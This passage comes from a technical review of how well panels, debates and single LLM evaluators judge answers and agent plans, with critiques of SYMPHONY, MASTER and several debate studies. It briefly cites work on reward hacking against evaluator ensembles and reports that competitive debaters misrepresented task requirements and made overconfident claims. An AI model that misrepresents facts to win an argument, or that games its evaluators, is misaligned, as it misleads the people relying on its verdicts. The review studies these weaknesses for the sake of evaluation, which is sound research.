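Real models fall somewhere between independence and full overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, with the majority label from 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among k voters into an equivalent number of independent votes:

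k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best. On two other collections, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But finding the best member takes labelled examples, and without them a panel is safer than picking one model. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, though the models' errors overlapped heavily on the clearer items too.

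A panel can still be useful when its members overlap heavily. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping products, used 21 evaluator configurations. They were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they beat each one alone.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. For two evaluators that miss faults at rates p₁ and p₂, with correlation ρ between their misses, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which both miss the same fault:

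p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If each evaluator misses 25% of faults and ρ is 0.36, both miss 13.0% of faults. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 11.1%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each evaluator's miss rate to 20% reduces it to 9.8%. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.36 for pairs within a model family and 0.26 for pairs across families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. In their experiments, mixing families lowered the rate of shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the rate rose slightly.

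Choosing more accurate models also tends to make a panel less independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement within a panel does not reveal the errors that all its members share. These studies concern finished claims, labels and answers, so the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller for half-finished plans.

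### SYMPHONY: different models take turns

SYMPHONY runs MCTS with a pool of three models. The larger version uses GPT-4, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, and the smaller one uses open models with seven or eight billion parameters each. One model proposes an action, and the same model or another scores the resulting state.

For each call, a scheduler picks the model with the highest total of its track record and a bonus that favors models used less. The track record is the average score of the states that the model's own actions led to, so it measures how good the model's proposals look rather than how accurately it scores. It also has little influence, because scores run from 0 to 1 and Zhu and colleagues multiply the bonus by 20. After 100 calls, a model whose track record is 0.3 better than another's will have had only about three more calls, so the models more or less take turns.

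The scoring model returns a value Z and a confidence C, both between 0 and 1. The final score is

R = Z · (1 − E), where E = −C ln C − (1 − C) ln(1 − C)

E is the entropy of the confidence, which is highest at C = 0.5. In one example, the agent must name the network that aired a show whose third season ended with the episode "Human Error". Its first search finds no exact match, and the evaluator gives a value of 0.40 with confidence 0.55, for a final score of 0.12. Later the agent finds the page for *House*, which mentions Fox. The evaluator gives 0.92 with confidence 0.85, for a final score of 0.53.

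The discount can misrank states, as these invented scores show.

| State | Value | Confidence | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising, evaluator unsure | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Mediocre, evaluator sure | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Promising, evaluator has almost no confidence | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

Uncertainty always lowers the score instead of moving it towards the middle. A good state that is hard to judge can therefore score below a mediocre one, a false alarm caused by the arithmetic alone. The last row shows that an evaluator that reports almost no confidence gets the same small discount as one that reports near certainty, because entropy is the same at 0.1 and 0.9.

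Taking turns also loses the benefit of a vote. If each call goes to one of three evaluators that are each 75% accurate, the verdicts are 75% accurate, however different the evaluators' errors are. Drawing agents at random from a pool can even produce more expected errors than using a single agent. Zhu and colleagues claim to prove that it always produces fewer, provided that at least one agent is right at each step and no agent is right at all of them. But suppose agent A is wrong only on the first of ten steps, and agent B is wrong on the other nine. Both conditions hold, yet choosing between them at random gives five expected errors, while A alone makes one. The proof includes the steps where a single agent is wrong and the pool might be right, but omits those where the agent is right and the pool might be wrong.

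SYMPHONY does some averaging indirectly. Different models score successive states on a branch, and backpropagation combines their scores, so one model's quirks have less influence on a long branch. But if one model tends to give higher scores than another, two sibling states may rank differently just because different models scored them.

### What SYMPHONY's results can attribute to its evaluators

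Zhu and colleagues tested the system on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article; WebShop, a simulated shop; and MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The baselines include LATS, an earlier tree search that uses a single model. The table shows exact-match accuracy for HotpotQA, success rates for WebShop and the share of problems solved for MBPP.

| System | HotpotQA | WebShop | MBPP |
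|---|---|---|---|
| LATS, GPT-4 | 71% | 38% | 81.1% |
| MASTER, GPT-4 | 76% | 50% | 91.0% |
| SYMPHONY, GPT-4 only | 76% | 60% | 91.2% |
| SYMPHONY, larger pool | 79% | 72% | 96.5% |
| SYMPHONY, smaller pool | 59% | 56% | 92.7% |
| Smaller pool without the entropy discount | 51% | 49% | 89.2% |

The larger pool beats GPT-4 alone on all three benchmarks, but Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 are newer than GPT-4 and may be better at these tasks. A run with DeepSeek-V3 alone would have helped to test this. A fairer comparison added two much weaker models to GPT-4 on WebShop. The success rate rose from 60% to 62%, and the average score, which gives credit for partly suitable purchases, rose from 0.80 to 0.83. The gain in average score was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01), so adding weaker models can help a stronger one.

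Using several models probably helped more with proposing actions than with scoring them. On MBPP, the four actions proposed at a state were all different less than 20% of the time with one small model, and more than 80% of the time with three models.

The ablation that comes closest to isolating the evaluator removes the entropy discount. Without it, the smaller pool scored eight points lower on HotpotQA, seven lower on WebShop and 3.5 lower on MBPP, so the discount seems to help despite its odd behaviour. But both versions use one model per state, so the ablation doesn't test a panel. Testing one would require all three models to score every state.

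### MASTER: one model checks its own step

On HotpotQA, SYMPHONY gets immediate feedback on whether an answer is correct and can keep searching if it isn't. Gan and colleagues object to this feedback because a real user's question comes without an answer key. Without one, simulating the remaining steps to reach an answer gives no objective reward, so MASTER drops the simulation phase and relies on GPT-4's own scores.

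Each "agent" in MASTER is one node of the search tree. GPT-4 writes a thought, takes an action and reads the result. It then checks the key facts in that step in response to a second prompt, called validation. In response to a third prompt, called assessment, it gives a score and its confidence in the score. If the step gives a final answer, GPT-4 also decides whether to accept it. If GPT-4 rejects the answer, MASTER backpropagates the answer's low score.

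An agent's first score is r₀, with confidence c₀. Until a rejected answer reaches it, its priority in the search is just r₀. After n rejections the priority becomes

c₀ · r₀ + (1 − c₀) · r̄ + [1 / (10√2 · c₀)] · √(ln N / n)

Here r̄ is the average score of the rejected answers and N is the number of rejections that have reached the agent's parent. Low confidence gives later evidence more weight and increases the exploration bonus.

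In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, the question is which American comedienne and television host appeared in *Dawn French's Girls Who Do Comedy*. One agent looks up Whoopi Goldberg and gets 8 out of 10, with confidence 7. A sibling agent searches for American comediennes, finds Joan Rivers described as a television host, and gets 6 with confidence 9. The search follows the higher-scoring branch, where two new agents answer "Whoopi Goldberg" and GPT-4 rejects both answers with a score of 2. The search then turns to the other branch and answers "Joan Rivers".

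The two agents that gave the same wrong answer were the same model reading the same context, so their errors weren't independent and the second agent added nothing.

Under the published formula, the search should not have changed branches at that point, because the Goldberg branch still has a priority of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.60 for its rival. Perhaps the program skips agents it has already expanded. A plain average of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 would be 0.40. The confidence weight stays the same however many rejections follow, so they can only partly correct a confident first score. If c₀ is 1, rejections do not change the estimated value. When an agent misses a fault and is confident in its score, the error is therefore harder to undo in MASTER than in ordinary MCTS.

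### The ablation of MASTER's evaluator

Gan and colleagues tested MASTER on 100 tasks from each of the same three benchmarks and averaged three runs. They compared it with LATS, the simpler agents ReAct and Reflexion, and specialised systems for each benchmark. Their table lists MASTER at 80% on WebShop and LATS at 38%, but these appear to be different measures. In the SYMPHONY paper, 0.80 is MASTER's average score with partial credit, and 38% is LATS's success rate. MASTER leads LATS on both measures, by 0.80 to 0.76 in average score and by 50% to 38% in success rate.

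The WebShop column below uses the average score.

| Version of MASTER | HotpotQA | WebShop | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.0% | 80.0% | 91.0% |
| Without validation | 62.3% | 56.3% | 86.3% |
| Random first scores | 23.3% | 15.7% | 74.3% |
| One new agent per expansion instead of two | 73.3% | 79.7% | 90.3% |

Replacing GPT-4's first scores with random ones isolates the evaluator's effect, which is very large. On HotpotQA, search with random scores does worse than ReAct, which gets 42% without search.

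However, the last row suggests that the scores matter little for choosing between sibling steps, since the system works almost as well without siblings. MASTER allows only three expansions per HotpotQA question. Sensible scores normally rise as the agent makes progress, which keeps the search moving forward, while random scores send the search back to old steps until the expansions run out. An evaluator could prevent this backtracking without being good at finding faults.

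The validation result is more relevant to debate. The system does better when GPT-4 writes neutral notes on a step before scoring it, possibly because the notes improve the scores. This makes it more plausible that some of the benefit of debate in Yu and colleagues' web agent came from giving the judge any notes at all. But later agents also read the validation text when they choose their actions, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the notes on scoring.

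### A council, a validator and an actual panel

*Task-Aware LLM Council with Adaptive Decision Pathways for Decision Support* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses which of three models acts by comparing the current trajectory with each model's past successes. A randomly drawn model then scores the result. The system combines that score with the success record of the most similar past trajectory, giving more weight to whichever signal varies more among sibling states. However, high variation doesn't show that a signal is accurate, because a random scorer's scores would also vary a lot.

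With small open models, the full council succeeded on 57% of WebShop tasks, compared with 51% using only the model's score and 39% using only the success record. Deciding what to do next by majority vote did worse than drawing a model at random, with 46% against 48% on WebShop and 73% against 85% on the programming benchmark HumanEval. These votes didn't score states, so the results aren't evidence against a scoring panel, but they show that voting doesn't always help.

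In an earlier design, from *Improving LLM Reasoning with Multi-Agent Tree-of-Thought Validator Agent* (Haji, Tabar and colleagues, 2024), several reasoners each searched a tree and submitted one finished chain of reasoning. A validator passed or failed each chain, and only those that passed counted in the vote. On 500 school maths problems, accuracy with GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 75.4% for a single tree search to 84.2%, while accuracy with the stronger GPT-4o-mini rose only from 91.6% to 92.2%. The experiment didn't include a vote without the validator, so the vote itself may account for much of the gain.

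*Mulberry* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) puts a panel inside a tree search that produces training data for models that answer questions about images. Several models extend a line of reasoning, and all of them score every new step. The search averages the scores and deletes any step whose average is below a threshold, along with everything after it. Huang and colleagues argue that a model finds another model's errors more easily than its own. Averaging also limits the effect of one mistaken low score. For example, a step that gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 has an average of 0.6 and survives a threshold of 0.5, but it would also survive if the model that gave 0.1 were the only one to notice a real fault.

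### When only one evaluator sees the fault

In the earlier Toyota search example, the agent is about to accept the newest ad as the cheapest. If each of three evaluators independently has a 30% chance of detecting the sort-order error, at least one detects it 65.7% of the time, but a majority does so only 21.6% of the time. A majority vote therefore does worse than a single evaluator, because each evaluator is more likely to miss the error than detect it. If an evaluator that detected the error always changed the others' verdicts, a debate would catch it about three times as often as a majority vote. If all three evaluators miss the error on the same occasions, neither method can do better than 30%.

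A panel could instead reject a state whenever any member objects. The table assumes three evaluators with independent errors. Each has the illustrative error rates from the discussion of over-caution, missing 40% of faults and raising false alarms on 5% of good states.

| Rule | Missed faults | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 40% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| Reject if any member objects | 6.4% | 14.3% |

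The majority rule nearly eliminates false alarms but does little about missed faults. Rejecting a state on any objection does the opposite, which would be risky in a search that deletes branches. If the models all made the same errors, all three rows would be the same. Neither rule includes a way to check whether an objection is sound, which is the main thing debate could add.

A panel also avoids some of debate's risks. No member has to object to a state that looks fine, unlike the negative debater in Yu and colleagues' web agent. Because members don't read one another's arguments, one member's fluent but mistaken argument can't persuade the others, and their errors stay as independent as they were at the start.

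Three evaluators scoring a state separately make three model calls, the same number as the web agent's two debaters and judge, but the evaluators can all run at once. Giving both methods the same states and the same three models would show whether the debaters' arguments improve the scores more than two extra votes would, but none of the evaluations of the systems here includes that comparison.

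## Controlled tests of whether exchanging arguments adds accuracy

Researchers have compared debate with voting on tasks other than planning, mostly questions with a known answer. On these tasks, debate usually does no better than a vote or one model allowed the same amount of thinking, and sometimes it does much worse. The largest gains come from a logic-puzzle experiment that didn't test how much the agents would have gained by thinking longer alone.

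### Finding errors in a finished response

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to criticising a plan. In it, an evaluator reads a task and a language model's response, and decides whether the response contains an error. The responses come from the RealMistake benchmark and cover three tasks: writing a maths problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a question can be answered.

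In the competitive version, two models argue for opposite verdicts and a judge decides, much as in Yu and colleagues' web agent. In the consensus-seeking version, the models read each other's answers and revise their own, as in Du's procedure. Chen and colleagues also designed a collaborative version, in which debaters must support their claims with quotations that a program checks against the text. They also look for weaknesses in their own claims, concede the other side's good points and add missing evidence. If the two models agree at the start, there is no debate. The judge uses the same model as the first debater.

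The main measure is the F2 score. If an evaluator catches C faults, misses M and raises F false alarms,

F2 = 5C / (5C + 4M + F)

so a missed fault costs four times as much as a false alarm. The table shows the results for GPT-4's responses, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B as the debaters and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The error counts are reconstructed from the F1 and F2 scores for each task (F1 gives both kinds of error equal weight), and they reproduce those scores exactly.

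| Evaluator | Average F2 | Missed faults, out of 259 | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 82.2% | 31 | 121 | 152 |
| Llama-3.1-70B alone | 81.7% | 33 | 117 | 150 |
| Vote | 81.5% | 33 | 122 | 155 |
| Competitive debate | 56.4% | 118 | 63 | 181 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 85.0% | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Collaborative debate | 86.3% | 14 | 138 | 152 |

Collaborative debate has the best F2 score, but it makes as many errors as GPT-4o-mini alone, because it catches 17 more faults and raises 17 more false alarms. A harsher single evaluator might do the same. F2 strongly rewards harshness. If 60% of the responses were faulty, which would fit these counts, an evaluator that called every response faulty would score 88.2%, higher than any score in the table.

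The competitive debate did the opposite, nearly halving the false alarms and almost quadrupling the missed faults. Making one debater object therefore does not automatically lead to over-caution, because the other debater also gives the judge reasons to excuse a real fault. Chen and colleagues found that competitive debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in place of Llama, the competitive debate missed 203 of the 259 faults. With the original pair but Llama as first debater and judge, its F2 score was 80.2%, so the result depends heavily on which model judges.

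The collaborative debate's lead in F2 is probably not due to chance. Over ten repeated runs, it beat the better single model by 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge and by 2.1 points with Llama. The results were less reliable with a weaker partner, as adding Mistral-Small to GPT-4o-mini lowered the average from 81.0% to 79.4%, while adding it to Llama raised the average from 77.3% to 79.8%.

Extra computation also fails to explain the lead. Collaborative debate, at about 14,700 tokens per response, beat a majority vote over 14 samples from either model. But a majority vote mostly removes random errors and leaves the evaluator about as strict as before. A vote that flagged a response whenever, say, a quarter of the samples objected would match the debate's strictness more closely.

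Chen and colleagues use these results to argue that debate lost to a single model in earlier studies because of what the debaters had to do. They say a debater who has to win gains nothing from being informative, while one who has to agree drops objections that matter. Their proof for competitive debate uses the theory of "cheap talk", in which sending a message does not itself change the sender's payoff. Such a debate can always settle into a stable outcome where the arguments carry no information, so it guarantees no improvement. However, the proof judges competitive debate by its worst stable outcome and the other two by their best, so much of the ranking follows from the definitions. The experiment is better evidence that instructions matter, since the same two models scored from 56% to 86%.

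The collaborative instructions would be easy to try in a web agent. Quoting from the page would have shown that the Corolla in Yu and colleagues' example was over budget. The verdict on whether there is an error suits finished responses better than partial plans, because the agent may be about to fix what a debater reports. An unsorted page of results, for example, is a fault only if the agent never sorts it.

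### Voting against debate

A debate that ends in a vote combines the exchange of arguments with the counting of several answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two by counting the votes before any agent had read another's answer. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, which covered subjects including arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy for debates in which every agent reads all the others' answers.

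| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five agents, vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five agents, vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

On average, two rounds of debate are more accurate than a single agent but less accurate than voting, and longer debates do worse. The results differ greatly between tasks. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% with voting and 76% with two rounds of debate. Without that benchmark, Qwen's averages are about the same, at 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with debate, while Llama still scores about 2.5 points higher with voting.

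Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how an agent changes its mind. Suppose an evaluator has three units of belief in the right verdict and two in the wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five verdicts, its own included, and adds one unit for each. If all five evaluators start out alike, three of the five verdicts will be right on average, and the evaluator's expected belief becomes

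(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 60%

which is where it started. In a particular debate the belief may rise or fall, but the average doesn't move. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Voting does help: a majority of five independent evaluators is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate in this example, a majority is right only 66.7% of the time, because the evaluators have read the same verdicts and now tend to make the same mistakes.

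The model leaves out the content of the arguments, so "The newest ads come first" has the same effect on an evaluator as "looks good to me". The theorem therefore shows that debate can't help agents that only count how many others hold each view. Whether real models do more than that is an empirical question. In these experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round.

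Choi and colleagues also tried to improve the debate. When agents kept any answer that matched the majority, Qwen's average after two rounds rose from 73.3% to 76.3%, about what voting achieves without a debate. When agents instead kept any correct answer, it reached 82.9% after five rounds. This second method requires the answer key, but it shows that correct answers often appear during a debate and are then dropped. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, address the same weakness in voting, which can fail even when individual agents are right, by having the judges discuss the case instead.

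Results were similar with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 94.3% on school maths with voting and 94.0% with two rounds of debate. When the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate beat voting on medical questions by 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

This bears directly on Yu and colleagues' web agent. Its single evaluator averages 20 sampled scores, so it already gets most of the benefit of voting, yet the debate that replaced it did slightly better. It is also unclear how far Choi and colleagues' result extends to faults that most evaluators overlook. Their theory assumes that each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other. That assumption fails for the sort-order error in the earlier Toyota example, where a majority vote does worse than a single evaluator.

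### The same budget for thinking

Several agents also produce more reasoning than one. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and several multi-agent designs the same cap on thinking tokens, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Each question requires combining several facts in sequence. In the debate design, two debaters answer separately and criticise each other, then another model call produces the final answer. The table shows results averaged across four models and two question sets.

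| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, neither system could reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, the single agent was slightly ahead on average, by less than a point at the largest budgets. Debate was the most consistent of the multi-agent designs. With the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it beat the single agent on the harder questions by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. A prompt that encouraged the single agent to think longer raised its score to 45.5%, closing most of that gap.

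Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect this. Agents write their messages to one another from the context that the single agent sees in full, so the messages can't contain more information about the right answer than that context does. A perfect reasoner with the full context therefore does at least as well as one with only the messages.

However, a screenshot that shows "newest first" already contains the fault, so an argument that points to those words adds no information in this technical sense, but it may still change the verdict of an evaluator that had overlooked them. The judge in Yu and colleagues' agent sees both the screenshot and the arguments, so it has both C and M.

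Tran and Kiela recognise that real models use their context imperfectly, and they tested this by damaging the input. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, a chain of agents working in sequence beat the single agent. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which looks more like a long web trajectory full of product listings, the single agent stayed ahead. They didn't run the debate version on damaged inputs, so we don't know how it would compare.

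The cap also excludes prompt tokens, which matter for planning. An evaluator that uses debate to score a web page has to send the screenshots three times. On the other hand, questions like these take a whole chain of reasoning that can use a large budget, whereas a search needs hundreds of short verdicts. At 500 tokens, the smallest cap in the table that leaves room for useful reasoning, the two methods differ by only one point.

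### Logic puzzles, one step at a time

Debate looks far better in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), which tests agents on puzzles with four to nine characters. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The agents must work out each character's role from what the characters say, and each puzzle has one known solution.

The agents, usually three, each propose a full solution. They then discuss the characters one at a time, and after each discussion every agent can revise its answer for that character. Finally, they vote on each character's role separately, and a stronger model breaks ties. The table shows how often the solution was completely right.

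| Characters | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Average agent before | Average agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 27.1% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 22.7% | 44.9% |

These gains are large, but the vote is a poor baseline because, before the debate, it is right far less often than the average agent. Many teams mix strong and weak models, so two weak agents can outvote a strong one. A role-by-role count can also combine parts of solutions that don't fit together. Some of the improvement probably comes from weak agents adopting a strong agent's solution. Using the strong agent alone might have achieved much the same, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest member limits what a team can do.

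The agents also do much more work during the debate. With eight characters, each agent proposes a solution, makes eight arguments, reconsiders eight times and gives a final answer, which takes about 18 calls, compared with one for the initial proposal. A single agent that rechecked the puzzle character by character might also improve a great deal. Without that control, the 52-point gain on the smallest puzzles can't be credited to the exchange of arguments.

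The comparisons between teams are more informative. Teams of stronger models did better, and a mixture of strong models did slightly better than copies of one. Showing agents one another's confidence, going through the characters a second time, and changing the order of discussion each made no significant difference. Final accuracy was higher when the agents began without a clear majority, which fits the idea that debate helps only when agents disagree.

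The absolute gain fell from 52 points to 33 as the puzzles grew. In Yu and colleagues' web tasks, by contrast, only the hard ones clearly benefited. Harder puzzles have longer chains of deduction, which every agent may lose track of, whereas a web task can be hard because it has more chances for wrong turns, which may be easy to see once pointed out.

Discussing one step at a time would suit a plan well, since an evaluator could go through the trajectory action by action. But the evaluator couldn't test a judgment like "sorting by price was a good idea" until the search had gone further, whereas an agent solving the puzzle can test "Rachel is a knave" against every other statement.

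### Agents that give up right answers

Exchanging arguments helps a panel only if the members who are wrong can recognise a good argument. In the puzzle debates, agents that began in a correct majority ended up right over 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves much less often: 34.4% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5-mini, and 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one team. If two of three evaluators have missed the sort order, they form a wrong majority that the third has to persuade.

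Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, looked for the opposite change, from right answers to wrong ones. They formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each team voted before the debate and again after two rounds. The tests used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and were repeated five times. Debate lowered the team's accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons. The table shows some of them.

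| Team | Common sense | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |

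The two Llamas lost about seven or eight points on every benchmark when they debated with Mistral. Three Llamas debating each other lost only three or four, so including Mistral, the weaker model, seems to have made things worse. The evidence that Mistral also hurt GPT-4o-mini is much more limited, because a team with two GPTs lost at most 2.2 points, which is within the noise. Unequal ability isn't the only cause of the losses, since three copies of Mistral lost nine points on MMLU.

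Averaged over the ten teams, debate lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on both common sense and MMLU, and raised it by 0.3 on school maths. One plausible reason for the difference is that a reader can check a calculation line by line. There is little to check in a question about what people say of a product that doesn't last, where the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart", so the number of agents on each side may matter more. Judging whether a half-finished purchase is on track falls between the two in how much a reader can check.

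Agents were most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't reduce the harmful changes and in many cases increased them. The prompt may be part of the problem, since it offers the other agents' reasoning "as additional advice" and asks for an updated answer, which makes changing sound expected.

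Newer models may be less likely to change their answers during debate. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate opinion questions with no correct answer. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet the members' final choices matched their initial ones in more than 92% of comparisons. Telling the models to be critical changed their comments on each other's arguments far more than it changed their answers.

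In Yu and colleagues' web agent, this kind of pressure to conform falls only on the judge, because the debaters don't read each other's arguments or give verdicts. Qian's committee members each gave an answer before they met any opposition, which may have made them less likely to change it. The web agent's judge has no earlier answer to hold to, so a forceful objection may sway it more easily. An easy way to test this would be to have the judge write down a provisional score before it reads the arguments.

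### What the judge adds

A judge could make up for some of these weaknesses by weighing the arguments instead of counting votes. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, tested this with GPT-5-mini as the judge. If all the agents agree after the first round, their answer stands. Otherwise the judge marks each argument from 0 to 5 on eight qualities, such as factual grounding, logical structure and the handling of counterarguments, and marks the arguments again after a second round. If the same answer has the highest average mark both times, it wins. If not, the system uses a majority vote.

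The table compares this with a debate that stops as soon as a majority forms. Both use three agents.

| Debaters and task | One debater alone | Majority | GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MMLU | 55.0% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 69.4% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.6% | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, MMLU | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, legal contracts | 83.4% | 80.6% | 80.2% |

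The judge raised the weakest debaters' accuracy by nearly seven points and barely helped the others. Even in the best case, with GPT-5-mini judging Phi-4-mini's debates, accuracy on MMLU reached only 67.2%, while GPT-5-mini answers 90.8% of the questions correctly by itself. The judge can't step in when the debaters agree on a wrong answer, and it can only choose among answers they have proposed. It also scores how well each agent argued, so a wrong answer argued confidently can score well. When a model strong enough to judge is available, asking it the question directly is more accurate and takes less compute.

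The legal task is probably the most similar to reading a trajectory. Given passages from a contract, the model must determine whether the contract contains a certain kind of clause, so the evidence is in the text provided and the answer is yes or no. Three copies of GPT-5-mini that debated, with or without a judge, scored about three points lower than one copy alone.

For a planning agent, this suggests that a judge of the same strength as the debaters will add little by grading their arguments. The judge in Yu and colleagues' agent has a better role, because it reads the trajectory itself and can reach a verdict that neither debater proposed, such as "needs a few more actions". Bilgin and colleagues didn't test a judge with that freedom, so their results show more about the weakness of grading rhetoric than about what judges can do.

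### Training models to debate

Nearly all of these experiments use models not trained to debate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Self-Debate* that this is why exchanging arguments adds so little accuracy. They extend Choi and colleagues' model with "private critique", in which an agent judges the arguments for itself as well as counting the answers.

In the earlier example, an evaluator had three units of belief in the right verdict and two in the wrong one, and then added five units for the verdicts it read. Suppose its own critique adds another five, four of them to the right verdict. Its expected belief becomes

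(3 + 4 + 3) / (5 + 5 + 5) = 66.7%

instead of staying at 60%. The critique helps because it puts 80% of its weight on the right verdict, which is more than the evaluator's existing 60%. If it had put only two of its five units there, the expected belief would have fallen to 53.3%. A debate therefore helps on average only if reading the arguments makes an agent better at telling right from wrong than it already was.

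The gains also shrink, because the evaluator now has 15 units of belief and another round with the same advantage moves it by only four points instead of nearly seven. As the agents read more of the same text, their votes also become less independent. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why debates often peak after a round or two and then get worse.

Their training method is meant to improve the critique directly. The model writes eight solutions to a maths problem, and a program picks two of them, either at random or because they give the two most common answers. The model reads both and writes a new solution. Each of the first eight solutions and the new one earns +1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. When the program picks solutions with the two most common answers, it shuffles their order so that the model can't learn simply to prefer the first one.

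Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters in this way and tested them on competition maths, using five agents and one round of debate. These models debated better than models trained only to solve problems. They also became better at solving problems alone, which would raise the score of a debate or a vote even if their critique hadn't improved. Unlike Irving and colleagues' original proposal, which rewards a model for persuading a judge, this method rewards a model for being right after it has read conflicting arguments.

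Rewards are difficult to set for partial plans because the value of a state depends on the agent that will continue from it, whereas a maths answer is right or wrong whoever wrote it. A page of unsorted results may lead to success nine times in ten with a strong policy and twice in ten with a weak one. Training would need many states, each played out several times to estimate its success rate, and new play-outs whenever the policy changed much. This is practical in a text game, where the environment supplies the outcome, but on a live shopping site every play-out means real clicks, some of which would place orders.

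## Household and shopping tasks: calling a critic only when the agent is unsure

Debate seems to help most when an evaluator is likely to be wrong and to do the most harm when it is likely to be right. An obvious remedy is gating, or calling a critic or a debate only when a signal that takes little compute suggests it's needed. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) tests this with SAG (Self-improving Agent with Gated critique), an agent for household, grid-world and shopping tasks. With the paper's main model, SAG did at least as well as the same agent with a critic at every step, and used about a fifth of the tokens.

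SAG consults a single critic, without a debate. The critic proposes the next action instead of scoring a state, and there is no tree search, so the agent carries out every action it settles on. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses debate selectively, but to answer questions rather than to judge plans.

### Two signs of doubt

At each step, the environment lists the actions the agent can take, such as "go to cabinet 3". The agent writes a line of reasoning, and SAG then computes the average log-probability per token that the model gives to each action. A softmax turns these averages into probabilities q(a) that add up to 1. With n available actions, of which a₁ and a₂ are the two most probable, SAG computes

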